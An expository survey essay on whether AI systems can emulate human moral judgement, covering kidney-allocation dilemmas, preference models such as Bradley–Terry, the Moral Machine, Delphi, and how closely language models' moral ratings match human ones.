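# Whether AI systems can emulate human normative judgement in ethically complex decisions

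## What it would mean to emulate a normative judgement

A normative judgement is a judgement about what should or should not be done. Moral judgements are one kind, and legal judgements (this contract binds you) and social judgements (that joke was out of place) are others. For several decades, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether a machine could make such judgements, or at least reproduce the ones people make. The question is now a practical one, because AI systems already moderate content, recommend criminal sentences and rate borrowers. Anyone with a phone can also ask a language model, a program trained to predict text and then tuned to answer requests, whether to report a colleague or move a parent into care.

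Whether AI systems can emulate human judgement in ethically complex decisions depends a good deal on what "emulate" means. A system might reach the same conclusions as people but have nothing else in common with them.

### Judgements, facts and forecasts

"This dog is large and growls at strangers" is a factual judgement, while "This dog should not live in a flat" is a normative one. An experiment by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, suggests that a machine cannot emulate a normative judgement just by detecting the facts and looking up a rule. One group of participants marked whether dogs were large, badly groomed or aggressive, and another judged whether the dogs were fit to live in an apartment. Participants were more likely to mark a dog as having one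 of these features than to judge that it broke a rule against them. Machine-learning models trained on the feature labels likewise predicted more violations than models trained on people's direct verdicts. The gap remained when the researchers told the first group more about the setting, and it remained for the dogs that people disagreed about most. People who apply a rule evidently do something besides detecting its conditions, perhaps making allowances, and a system that only detects conditions will judge more harshly than they do.

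Predicting what people will say is also different from making a judgement. A survey can disprove the prediction that most respondents will choose the younger patient, but not the judgement that the younger patient should get the organ. Someone with a minority moral view can consistently accept the prediction and reject the judgement. The distinction matters because machine learning is best at prediction. A preference model, which is a statistical model fitted to people's past choices, predicts what people would choose. Treating its output as a judgement means inferring "A should be chosen" from "people would choose A", and the data do not justify that inference.

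### One kidney, two patients

Suppose one kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A is 32, has two alcoholic drinks a day and has no dependants. Patient B is 55, does not drink and has two dependants. Who should get the kidney?

This pair is invented, but its details come from real surveys. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people online to allocate a kidney between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. Vignettes (short written cases) like these leave out most of what a transplant team would consider, such as whether the organ is a clinical match. Kidney exchanges in the United States and Britain already use algorithms to match donors with patients. McElfresh and colleagues report that around 100,000 people need a transplant, and that about 22,000 transplants took place in 2020.

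The case is useful because sensible people disagree about it, and because they can agree on a patient while disagreeing about why.

### The trolley problem and two kinds of moral judgement

The trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, is a standard case in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and the driver can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) recounts later variants. In one, a bystander controls the switch instead of the driver. In another, the only way to save the five is to push an onlooker off a bridge onto the tracks. People react differently to these cases, even though each is a choice between one death and five.

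A utilitarian judges an act by its total good and bad results. For a utilitarian, five deaths are worse than one, so the driver should steer, the bystander should throw the switch and, unless pushing does some further harm, the person on the bridge should push. A deontologist starts from duties and prohibitions that results do not simply override. A deontologist may let the driver steer because the single death is a side effect of saving the five, but still forbid the push because it uses a person's body as the means of rescue. Some deontologists would not throw the bystander's switch either.

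The labels describe the grounds of a judgement better than the verdict. In the driver's case, a utilitarian and a deontologist can agree on steering but on very little else. In the kidney case, a utilitarian would estimate the years of life each patient stands to gain, add the loss to B's dependants if B dies, and count A's drinking only to the extent that it endangers the transplant. A deontologist might hold that the two patients have an equal claim and that nobody's life ranks higher for being useful to others. That view excludes the dependants from consideration and may lead to a waiting list or a coin toss. Either of them could give the kidney to A.

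### From written rules to language models

Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s first popularized the idea of a moral machine. Every robot in them was built to follow three laws, which in order of priority forbade harming humans, required obedience and required self-preservation. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, observes that Asimov wrote many stories about the problems these laws caused, because the laws conflict with one another and different humans give conflicting orders.

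Machine ethics became an academic field in the 2000s, and its best-known classification dates from 2006. James Moor explains it with everyday machines in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that reduced the use of children to ride camels in Qatar. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation, work out what should be done and resolve conflicts between principles. A *full ethical agent* can do all that and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adults are the prime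 example.

Moor thought research should aim at explicit agents, since full agency was too ambitious a goal and implicit agency too modest. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) had allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Allen and colleagues also set full agency aside. They saw the engineering problem as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents, whether or not they really were.

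Wallach describes two routes to such a machine. In the top-down route, a programmer picks an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the Golden Rule, and writes it into the system's controls. The system then has to frame the problem, calculate consequences, settle conflicts between rules and know something about human motives, and it may never have enough information to finish. In the kidney case, somebody must decide in advance how many of A's future years one of B's dependants is worth. In the bottom-up route, the system learns from experience, reward or simulated evolution, and nobody writes the theory down. Wallach expected this to be slow and could not see what goal to give a system that had to discover the right goal for itself. A system that learns from people's kidney choices will also learn any flaws in those choices.

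For a long time, neither route made much progress. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls starting a project on AI and moral skill in 2019, when the available systems performed so badly that even minimal moral competence looked hopeless. Lazar says this changed when language models that could follow instructions arrived, and now rates the leading ones as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. That rating applies mostly to written cases, and Lazar concedes that whoever summarized a real situation in a few hundred words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters in it.

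Language models acquire their moral vocabulary indirectly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how training begins with text prediction. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's parameters to make the token that came next more probable. The resulting model can continue any text, whether a sermon or a threat. The developer then trains it on example requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning, so that it answers a question when before it might have added more questions. The next stage is reinforcement learning from feedback. Usually, people compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers people prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards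 answers that the reward model scores highly. Another AI system can replace the human raters, and many developers also write principles for the model to follow. In mathematics and programming, a checker can replace opinion by testing whether the answer is correct or the code runs.

No such checker exists for the kidney decision. A model's answer about A and B reflects what people have written about such cases, which answers raters liked and which principles the developer chose. Training combines Wallach's two routes, because the model learns from examples and is then given written principles. A fluent and sensible answer has at least two possible explanations. Training may have produced a model that weighs the considerations, or one that reproduces how people sound when they weigh them.

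### Five senses of emulation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 people in every 100 would give the kidney to A and 40 would give it to B.

The least demanding sense of emulation is *same verdict*, where the system's conclusion matches the human one, usually the majority's in practice. A program with the single instruction "choose the younger patient" succeeds here because it returns A, as most people do.

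The program fails on *same spread of verdicts*, which requires that a system's answers to a question asked many times divide as a population's answers do, because it always returns A. Language models have shown a milder form of this failure. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put 14 choices from the earlier survey work to models of 2024 and 2025, 60 times each. Where the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally sided with the human majority. Across all 14 choices, though, about 17 per cent of the human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the eight models in the comparison. One might object that a single model, like a single doctor, need not vary its answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison fits the way people use these systems, with one model answering the same sort of question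 again and again. That seems right for a system that serves a whole country, but less so for one that advises a single ward.

A die weighted 60 to 40 would match the spread of people's verdicts exactly without considering either patient, but it would not use the *same process*, meaning steps like those a person takes from case to verdict. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which those steps are visible and vary a lot. Many participants used age as a stand-in for life expectancy, while some worried that using age at all was discrimination. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, others gave priority only where the dependants were young, and one pointed out that having dependants doesn't guarantee that a patient will look after the kidney.

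Accurately predicting people's choices is weak evidence that a system reasons as they do. When Dickerson and colleagues tuned language models on people's kidney decisions, the best model predicted 77 per cent of further decisions. A small neural network also managed 77 per cent, and a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, managed 78. These mechanisms are very different, and we cannot tell from the scores which of them, if any, resembles human thought. Such resemblance may not always be worth having. Wallach concluded that whether a moral machine needs emotions, a body and social skills depends on its job, since a financial system can calculate welfare without them, whereas a robot that cares for patients has to read how they feel.

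*Responsiveness to the same reasons* means that the verdict changes when a relevant consideration changes, and otherwise stays the same. A system can copy the steps of a person's judgement and still lack this responsiveness. Suppose a system has learned to infer life expectancy from age, and a scan then shows that A, the younger patient, has a cancer likely to kill within two years. A person who used this shortcut would drop it, because they preferred the younger patient for the sake of a longer life. A system with only the shortcut would still choose A. A system can also fail by responding to something irrelevant, such as the order of the descriptions. When Dickerson and colleagues described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preferred patient in about a third of the 14 choices, and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched in none.

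A system might also respond to all the right reasons by steps no human takes, so the five senses are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on work by Haas and colleagues to distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally acceptable outputs by whatever means, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable.

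A system could pick out every relevant consideration about A and B and revise its verdict exactly when it should, yet still have no concern for who lives. Blaming it for a bad decision might also make no sense. It would then fall short of full moral agency, though how far short depends on the definition. Moor's 2006 wording, as quoted in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a full ethical agent as one that makes explicit ethical judgements and "generally is competent to reasonably justify them". A good language model has some claim to meeting that description, but a far weaker claim to having the consciousness and free will that Moor's later articles list. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a similarly high bar, reserving a strong sense of moral competence for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others,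 and concludes that current models do not reach it. Lazar distinguishes between knowing which action the reasons support and being disposed to take it, which requires no view about consciousness. An AI system can have the knowledge without the disposition, as can a moral philosopher.

Moor doubted that good ethical decisions require features machines lack, such as consciousness and free will. A chess program has neither, yet it plays excellent chess because it gets the information it needs and processes it well. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nothing settles who should receive a kidney in the way that the rules of chess settle who has won. Moor proposed testing a machine by comparing its justifications with those of good human decision-makers, since people disagree too much for matching verdicts to be convincing.

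Having the standing to decide is separate from all five. In Moor's example, a robot might be entirely competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would still be justified in choosing it herself. But Moor also allowed that after Hurricane Katrina, when the human relief effort was dangerously incompetent, a more competent and less biased machine might have been the wiser choice to distribute the aid. Full moral agency doesn't confer authority either, since any passer-by outside the hospital is a full moral agent and has no say over who gets the kidney.

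## Learning people's moral choices from data

A machine that learns moral choices from data needs many examples, which are usually collected by showing people two options at a time, such as two patients, and recording which one they choose. Researchers describe each option by a few features, fit a formula that turns the features into a score, and use the scores to predict choices nobody has made yet. The most common formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, and it treats every comparison as a contest between two players. The reward models that developers use to train language models apply the same idea to pairs of draft answers.

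### From choices to weights

Suppose a survey shows people many pairs of kidney patients who differ in age, daily drinks and number of dependants. The researchers assume that each patient has a *utility*, a single number that is higher the stronger the case for giving that patient the kidney. They also assume that this number is a weighted sum of the features:

u = −0.03 × age − 0.5 × drinks + 0.4 × dependants

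These weights are invented, and they happen to favour Patient B, unlike the 60–40 split imagined earlier. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the gap between two utilities into a probability:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(B) − u(A))))

If the gap is zero, the probability is 50 per cent. As the gap grows in B's favour, the probability rises towards 100 per cent without ever reaching it. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both utilities does not change the probability.

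| | Patient A (32, two drinks, no dependants) | Patient B (55, no drinks, two dependants) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.96 | −1.65 |
| Drinks | −1.00 | 0 |
| Dependants | 0 | +0.80 |
| Utility | −1.96 | −0.85 |

The gap is 1.11, so the model predicts that people choose B 75 per cent of the time.

In practice, a computer estimates the weights from the survey using maximum likelihood estimation. It starts with a guess, calculates how probable those weights make the choices people made, and adjusts the weights until no further change would make those choices more probable. The fitted weights also show how the factors trade off against each other. Here, one dependant offsets about 13 years of age (0.4 divided by 0.03), and one daily drink counts against a patient about as much as 17 years of age. In the top-down route, a programmer had to decide how many years a dependant was worth, whereas here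 the number comes from the survey choices, though possibly no respondent would defend it.

The prediction depends heavily on which features the researchers include. If they drop dependants from the formula and keep the other weights the same, the gap shrinks to 0.31 and the figure for B falls to 58 per cent, even though the patients are the same. Choosing the features is therefore a moral decision, and the researchers make it before the first participant arrives.

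The 75 per cent also has two possible meanings, because the formula is the same whether one person answered the question many times or many people answered it once each. In the first case, that person would pick B three times in four. In the second, three people in four would pick B.

### What pooling hides

Suppose a population has two equal groups. People in the first care a great deal about dependants and have a gap of +2 in favour of B, while people in the second care about age and have a gap of −2. By the formula, members of the first group choose B 88 per cent of the time and members of the second 12 per cent. A single model fitted to everybody's answers gives a gap of zero and predicts a 50 per cent chance of choosing B.

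That figure is accurate as a forecast of the total vote, but it doesn't describe any individual's view. Everyone in this population has a fairly firm preference, yet the model would also give 50 per cent if everyone were torn. A hospital that saw only the pooled figure might reasonably conclude that people don't mind which patient gets the kidney, when half of them would object strongly whichever patient was chosen.

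The obvious remedy is to fit a separate model to each person. This requires many answers from each person, and if the hospital wants one policy, it still has to find a way to combine the models.

### The Moral Machine and the simulated vote

The largest attempt to learn people's moral choices from data used the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars built by researchers at the MIT Media Lab. In each dilemma a car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses which of two groups will die. The groups are passengers or pedestrians, who may be crossing legally or illegally, and they include characters such as a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor or a dog. A session had 13 dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, though only 130 countries supplied 100 or more responses, according to MIT News.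 The paper finds that countries fall into three broad clusters by moral preference. Most players preferred to spare people who were obeying the law over people who might be jaywalking.

The experiment was designed to describe what people prefer. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using the same data to make decisions. They argued that philosophers have never agreed on a set of correct ethical principles, but that a machine can do without one if it aggregates people's opinions.

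The system proposed by Noothigattu and colleagues works in four steps. First, it collects comparisons, 18,254,285 of which came from 1,303,778 people through the Moral Machine. Second, it fits a utility to each person's answers, with a weight for each of 23 features. It does this with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry that uses the normal curve to turn differences in utility into probabilities. Third, it averages all 1.3 million sets of weights into one summary set, because a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate a million models. Finally, when a dilemma arises, the car scores the options with the summary weights and takes the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for cases where no technical way of avoiding the accident remains and the law doesn't settle the matter.

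Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters in their model. The option with the highest summary utility always wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for rising in somebody's ranking.

This result applies to the votes that the summary model generates, after the averaging has been done. Suppose 60 people in 100 have a gap of +2 in favour of B, and the other 40 have a gap of −4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, B would win a real vote with about 54 per cent, but the average gap is −0.4, so the summary model picks A. People whose answers follow one consideration very consistently get large weights, which count for more in an average.

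Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often the summary model's choice matched the winner of a simulated vote among the individual models. On 3,000 dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten, so disagreement seems to be rare in these data. These percentages compare one set of model outputs with another. They do not measure moral accuracy or how well the model matches what the public wants.

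The individual models may be poor, since each player gave only about 14 answers on average. In a test with artificial voters and only ten features, the method found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 answers per voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few, and point to later work that improves the estimates by assuming people's weights come from a common distribution. They also describe a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh where a few dozen donors, volunteers and recipients served as the voters. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. This seems a more promising use of the method than driverless cars, since the voters knew the problem and were affected by the results.

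*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticizes this change of purpose. Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, had described its aim as purely descriptive, but he and two of his co-authors also co-wrote the proposal to automate decisions with its data. The paper also raises the problem of how to tell whether a choice that scores well on such dilemmas is in fact moral. A narrower problem is that the Moral Machine showed players the sex, age and fitness of potential victims without first asking whether a car should consider these traits, so a model fitted to the answers will give each one a weight.

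### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked people which patients should get priority for a kidney. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys swap donors, in pairs or longer cycles. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, and a standard algorithm picks between them arbitrarily.

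The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as something that ought to count, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its total. The researchers kept only the top three attributes, so the rest of the study did not consider whether a patient had dependants.

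They then gave each attribute two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and 289 new participants judged every pair. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94 per cent of comparisons, while the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer won 6.4 per cent.

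A Bradley–Terry model turned these results into scores, with the top patient set at 1. The next patient scored 0.236 and the last 0.003. Noothigattu and colleagues objected to treating such scores as amounts of moral value, which would make saving the top patient worth more than four times as much as saving the next. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much, because nearly everyone may choose the same patient on the basis of a slight advantage.

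Freedman and colleagues shared the worry and tested how much it mattered. They used the scores only to break ties, so the algorithm would never give up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results of simulating five years of matching barely changed. Breaking ties therefore required little from the survey except a ranking, which is much easier to defend than exact weights.

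Even so, the effect on patients was large. The standard algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients of every kind. When the public's preferences broke the ties, the kind of patient the public ranked highest got a match nearly twice as often as the kind it ranked lowest, while the total number of matches stayed about the same. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. For patients in these pairs, a tie-break could decide whether they got a kidney at all. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They thought an exchange should first consult patients, donors and surgeons.

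### Thresholds, hierarchies and reasons

All of these models assume that people add up weighted features, or at least behave as if they do. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* checked this by asking 20 people in the United States to explain their kidney decisions aloud. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some thought that time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some considered only whether a patient had any dependants, and one of them explained that the suffering was enormous whether there was one child or two.

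A weighted sum cannot represent this participant's view that having dependants matters but their number does not. With a weight of 0.4 per dependant, the second child adds as much as the first, whereas for this participant it adds nothing. A model fitted to this person's answers would therefore give too little weight to the first child and too much to the second. Other participants ranked the features and considered dependants only when the years of life to be gained were close. For others, the importance of one feature depended on another, so that dependants counted only if the patient was young enough for the children to be young too.

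Statisticians can account for any one of these patterns once they know about it, for example by adding a yes-or-no feature for having dependants. But people differ in which patterns they use. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) have the model learn a rule for processing each feature before combining the results with a Bradley–Terry step or something similar. These models predicted kidney decisions at least as well as earlier ones, and a person can read the rules they learned. The simple weighted sum is still used. For example, *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), which studies how to combine voters' rankings fairly, fits one linear model per voter to both Moral Machine and kidney data.

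The interviews also revealed a problem that a better formula wouldn't fix. Some participants counted drinking against a patient because it suggested that the new kidney might not last. Others did so because they held the patient partly responsible for the illness. Both views could produce the same weight of −0.5. If a doctor then certifies that A's drinking poses no danger to the transplant, those worried about the kidney should drop the penalty, while those assigning blame may keep it. A model that has learned only the weight has no basis for choosing between these responses. It can match participants' verdicts on every case in the survey without responding to the same reasons.

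Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then came to see them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some wanted more information, which they said might change their answers. In a survey that records only "A" or "B", their choices would have counted the same as everyone else's.

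When the interviewers offered five descriptions of how a person might decide, many participants said that weighting features fitted them best. None could specify the weights beyond saying which features mattered more. The proportions are rough because there were only 20 participants, but people seem to recognize a weighted sum as an ideal and follow it only some of the time.

### Noise or learning

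Most of these surveys question each person once. If the same person would answer differently a week later, a model fitted to the first answers has learned something less stable than it appears. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

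When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals repeated their own choice about 99 per cent of the time. On controversial pairs, they changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. In the larger study, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the pairs), whereas careless answers should be quick. Participants also didn't regard these answers as slips, since a window asked them to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. People were more likely to switch when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, and this closeness was the best predictor of switching.

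Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, simple linear models of the same person in two different sessions agreed on 83 per cent of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 78 per cent for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to just 60 answers. When the researchers simulated someone who always followed the same fixed rules, the models of that simulated person agreed with one another on only 89 per cent of pairs.

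*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same team, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question, and most often when the features favoured different options. These changes made their answers harder to predict. A neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to each participant, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted weights were both unstable than for people for whom both were stable. For the unstable group, predictions usually got worse as more time passed after the training session.

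In the Bradley–Terry model, noise is variation in a person's choices while their weights stay fixed, and learning is a change in the weights themselves. Under the model, someone with a fixed gap of 1.11 will choose B three times in four and A the rest of the time, even though their values have not changed. Suppose a participant begins with a weight of 0.4 on dependants, then comes to feel that this is unfair to childless patients and drops it to zero. The probability of choosing B falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If the researchers pool the early and late answers, they will get a weight of about 0.2 and a probability of about 67 per cent, which describes a policy the participant never held.

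How to handle variation in a participant's answers across sessions depends on its cause. If the variation is noise, it makes sense to average over sessions. If the participant has learned something, the latest answers are better, and if they have got tired, the earliest may be best. Keswani and colleagues found that, among the roughly half of participants who gave steadier answers, the fitted models relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become bored after 200 kidney decisions and started to consider less of the information.

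The researchers conclude that nobody can settle this from choices alone, even choices collected over weeks, and that future surveys should ask people why they changed. That seems right, although reasons given afterwards can be unreliable too. Both studies asked members of the public about hypothetical patients, over two weeks at most. Transplant doctors' choices may be more stable, and people's values may change far more over a decade.

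### Delphi

All the models described so far need somebody to list the relevant features. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, did not. Users typed in a situation in ordinary English and got back a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a 2025 journal article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, gives the full account.

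To build Delphi, the researchers started from a language model with 11 billion parameters that was already trained on common-sense questions, reasoning that one can't judge whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin without knowing what happens next. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers. Most of these came from an existing set of everyday situations, and smaller sets covered short moral stories, social prejudice and clear-cut ethical cases. Delphi was sensitive to context in a way that earlier systems were not. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

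Jiang and colleagues took inspiration from John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could find the patterns in people's moral sense by collecting their judgements on many cases. They describe Delphi as a predictor of what people would say, and state that releasing the bank of judgements doesn't mean endorsing its contents.

On situations not used in training, Delphi matched the workers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 when given no examples. These models are now old, and the comparison favoured Delphi because it was trained on the same workers' answers to the same kinds of question. Delphi's score also depends on which situations the bank contains. Many are easy, such as "helping a friend", and a system can judge those well without being much help with a harder decision like the kidney case.

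A system trained on a crowd's judgements may learn the crowd's prejudices, and Delphi's crowd consisted mainly of educated white Americans. The researchers tested for this by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 kinds of people, on the assumption that everyone should have every right. Delphi denied the right in 1.3 per cent of cases overall, but in about 6 per cent of cases involving groups defined by social class or wealth, such as poor or homeless people. It was also poor at judging behaviour by customs outside the United States. For instance, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive.

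Some of these errors may have come from the wording. When the researchers changed "poor people have the right to own property" to "poor people *should* have the right", the overall failure rate fell from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. The original sentence can be read as a factual claim, and in many places poor people's rights do go unprotected. Delphi may have been responding to that claim instead of the moral one its makers intended.

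Other critics doubt that ordinary people are competent to judge such cases. Jiang and colleagues reply that studies have found crowds reliable for *describing* patterns of moral judgement. This answers the objection if people use Delphi only to describe those patterns, but it helps less if they use it to make decisions, as the researchers did when they tried it as a filter for hate speech and as a guide for steering story-writing programs towards kinder plots.

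Rawls eventually concluded that collecting judgements wasn't enough, and that ethics had to "work from both ends", with general principles correcting people's judgements as well as the reverse. Jiang and colleagues made two attempts in this direction. In one, they gathered new judgements on topics that Delphi had got wrong, mostly to do with social justice, and retrained it, which cut failures on the human-rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. In the other, they built a hybrid system for cases like committing genocide to create jobs, on which Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make. The hybrid breaks a situation into parts, judges each part with Delphi and with written rules such as "do not kill", and then looks for the overall verdict that contradicts the fewest of these judgements. In both cases somebody had to decide, on grounds other than the data, that the crowd or the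 model trained on it was mistaken.

### Asking for facts and asking for verdicts

People who label data have a problem similar to Delphi's trouble with "have" and "should have". The dog experiment described earlier was one of four in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues. The other three concerned an office or school dress code, a school meals policy and the rules of an online forum. Each rule banned three features, and each experiment used 2,000 images or comments. For every item, 20 people marked which features were present and 20 others judged whether it broke the rule.

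In all four experiments, applying the rule to the features one group marked produced more violations than the other group found by judging directly. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For more than a third of the meals, the two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain.

The rule also changed how people saw the facts. After giving a verdict, the second group marked which features were present, and they marked 11 of the 12 less often than the first group had. They were less likely to call a skirt short when someone could get into trouble for it. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference when they asked for the reasons before the verdict.

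One proposed explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt. If a labeller wrongly calls a dog large, the only harm is an inaccurate description, but if they wrongly find a violation, somebody could lose their pet. People may therefore want stronger evidence before finding a violation. This explanation fits the errors, which were mostly in one direction, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

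Training a model on the factual labels instead of the verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. On the forum comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2 per cent, while training the small model on verdicts improved it by more than 5 per cent.

The same thing could easily happen in the kidney example. Suppose a hospital has its staff mark which patients in old records were "heavy drinkers", and later applies a rule that puts heavy drinkers at the back of the queue. The staff might have marked patient A, who has two drinks a day, differently if they had known what the label was for. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes training data also publish the exact question the labellers answered.

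## How closely language models match human verdicts

Delphi's score was the share of workers' labels it reproduced, which works for labels like "okay" and "wrong". Research on general-purpose language models often uses ratings instead. People and a model both rate an act, say from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and researchers compare the two sets of ratings. The same model can score very well or only moderately, depending on how the ratings are compared.

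### Correlation and agreement

Pearson's correlation coefficient, the usual statistic, can be a perfect 1 even when a model rates every act too high or exaggerates the differences between acts. If people rate four acts 1, 2, 3 and 4 on average and a model rates them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1, although the model is two points too high every time. The calculation first subtracts each set's own average (2.5 for people, 4.5 for the model), so both sets become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two-point gap disappears. It then multiplies the paired numbers, adds up the products (which gives 5) and divides by a measure of how much the two sets vary (also 5). This division also removes differences in scale, so if people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1 and a model rates them −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is again 1.

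Agreement depends on the size of the gaps between the model's ratings and people's. A common measure is the mean squared error, which squares each gap before averaging so that large gaps count for more. In the first example it is 4. A high correlation is enough for judging which of two lies people consider worse, but finding out whether people think a particular lie is wrong at all requires agreement, because a model that rates everything two points too high will turn a −1 into a 1.

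*Can AI language models replace human participants* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 acts and ratings that people had given in earlier psychology studies. Much of the interest in this subject comes from that result. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.97 or more for four models on 30 of the same acts.

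Matthew Grizzard and colleagues asked 940 people to rate 60 good, bad and neutral situations, then compared the average ratings with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (an early GPT-3.5 model) and GPT-4o. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts better than people did, and bad acts worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, so the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

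Models also exaggerate human preferences when they make choices. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* put the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas to many models and measured how much each trait of the potential victims changed their chance of being spared, from 0 if the trait made no difference to 1 if it always decided the matter. GPT-4 models from March 2023 to January 2024 mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger. The effect of being human rather than an animal was over 0.9 for the models and 0.6 for people, and the effect of the victims' sex was 0.4 for the models and 0.1 for people. If a car company used such a model, its cars would act on a slight public preference much more consistently than people do.

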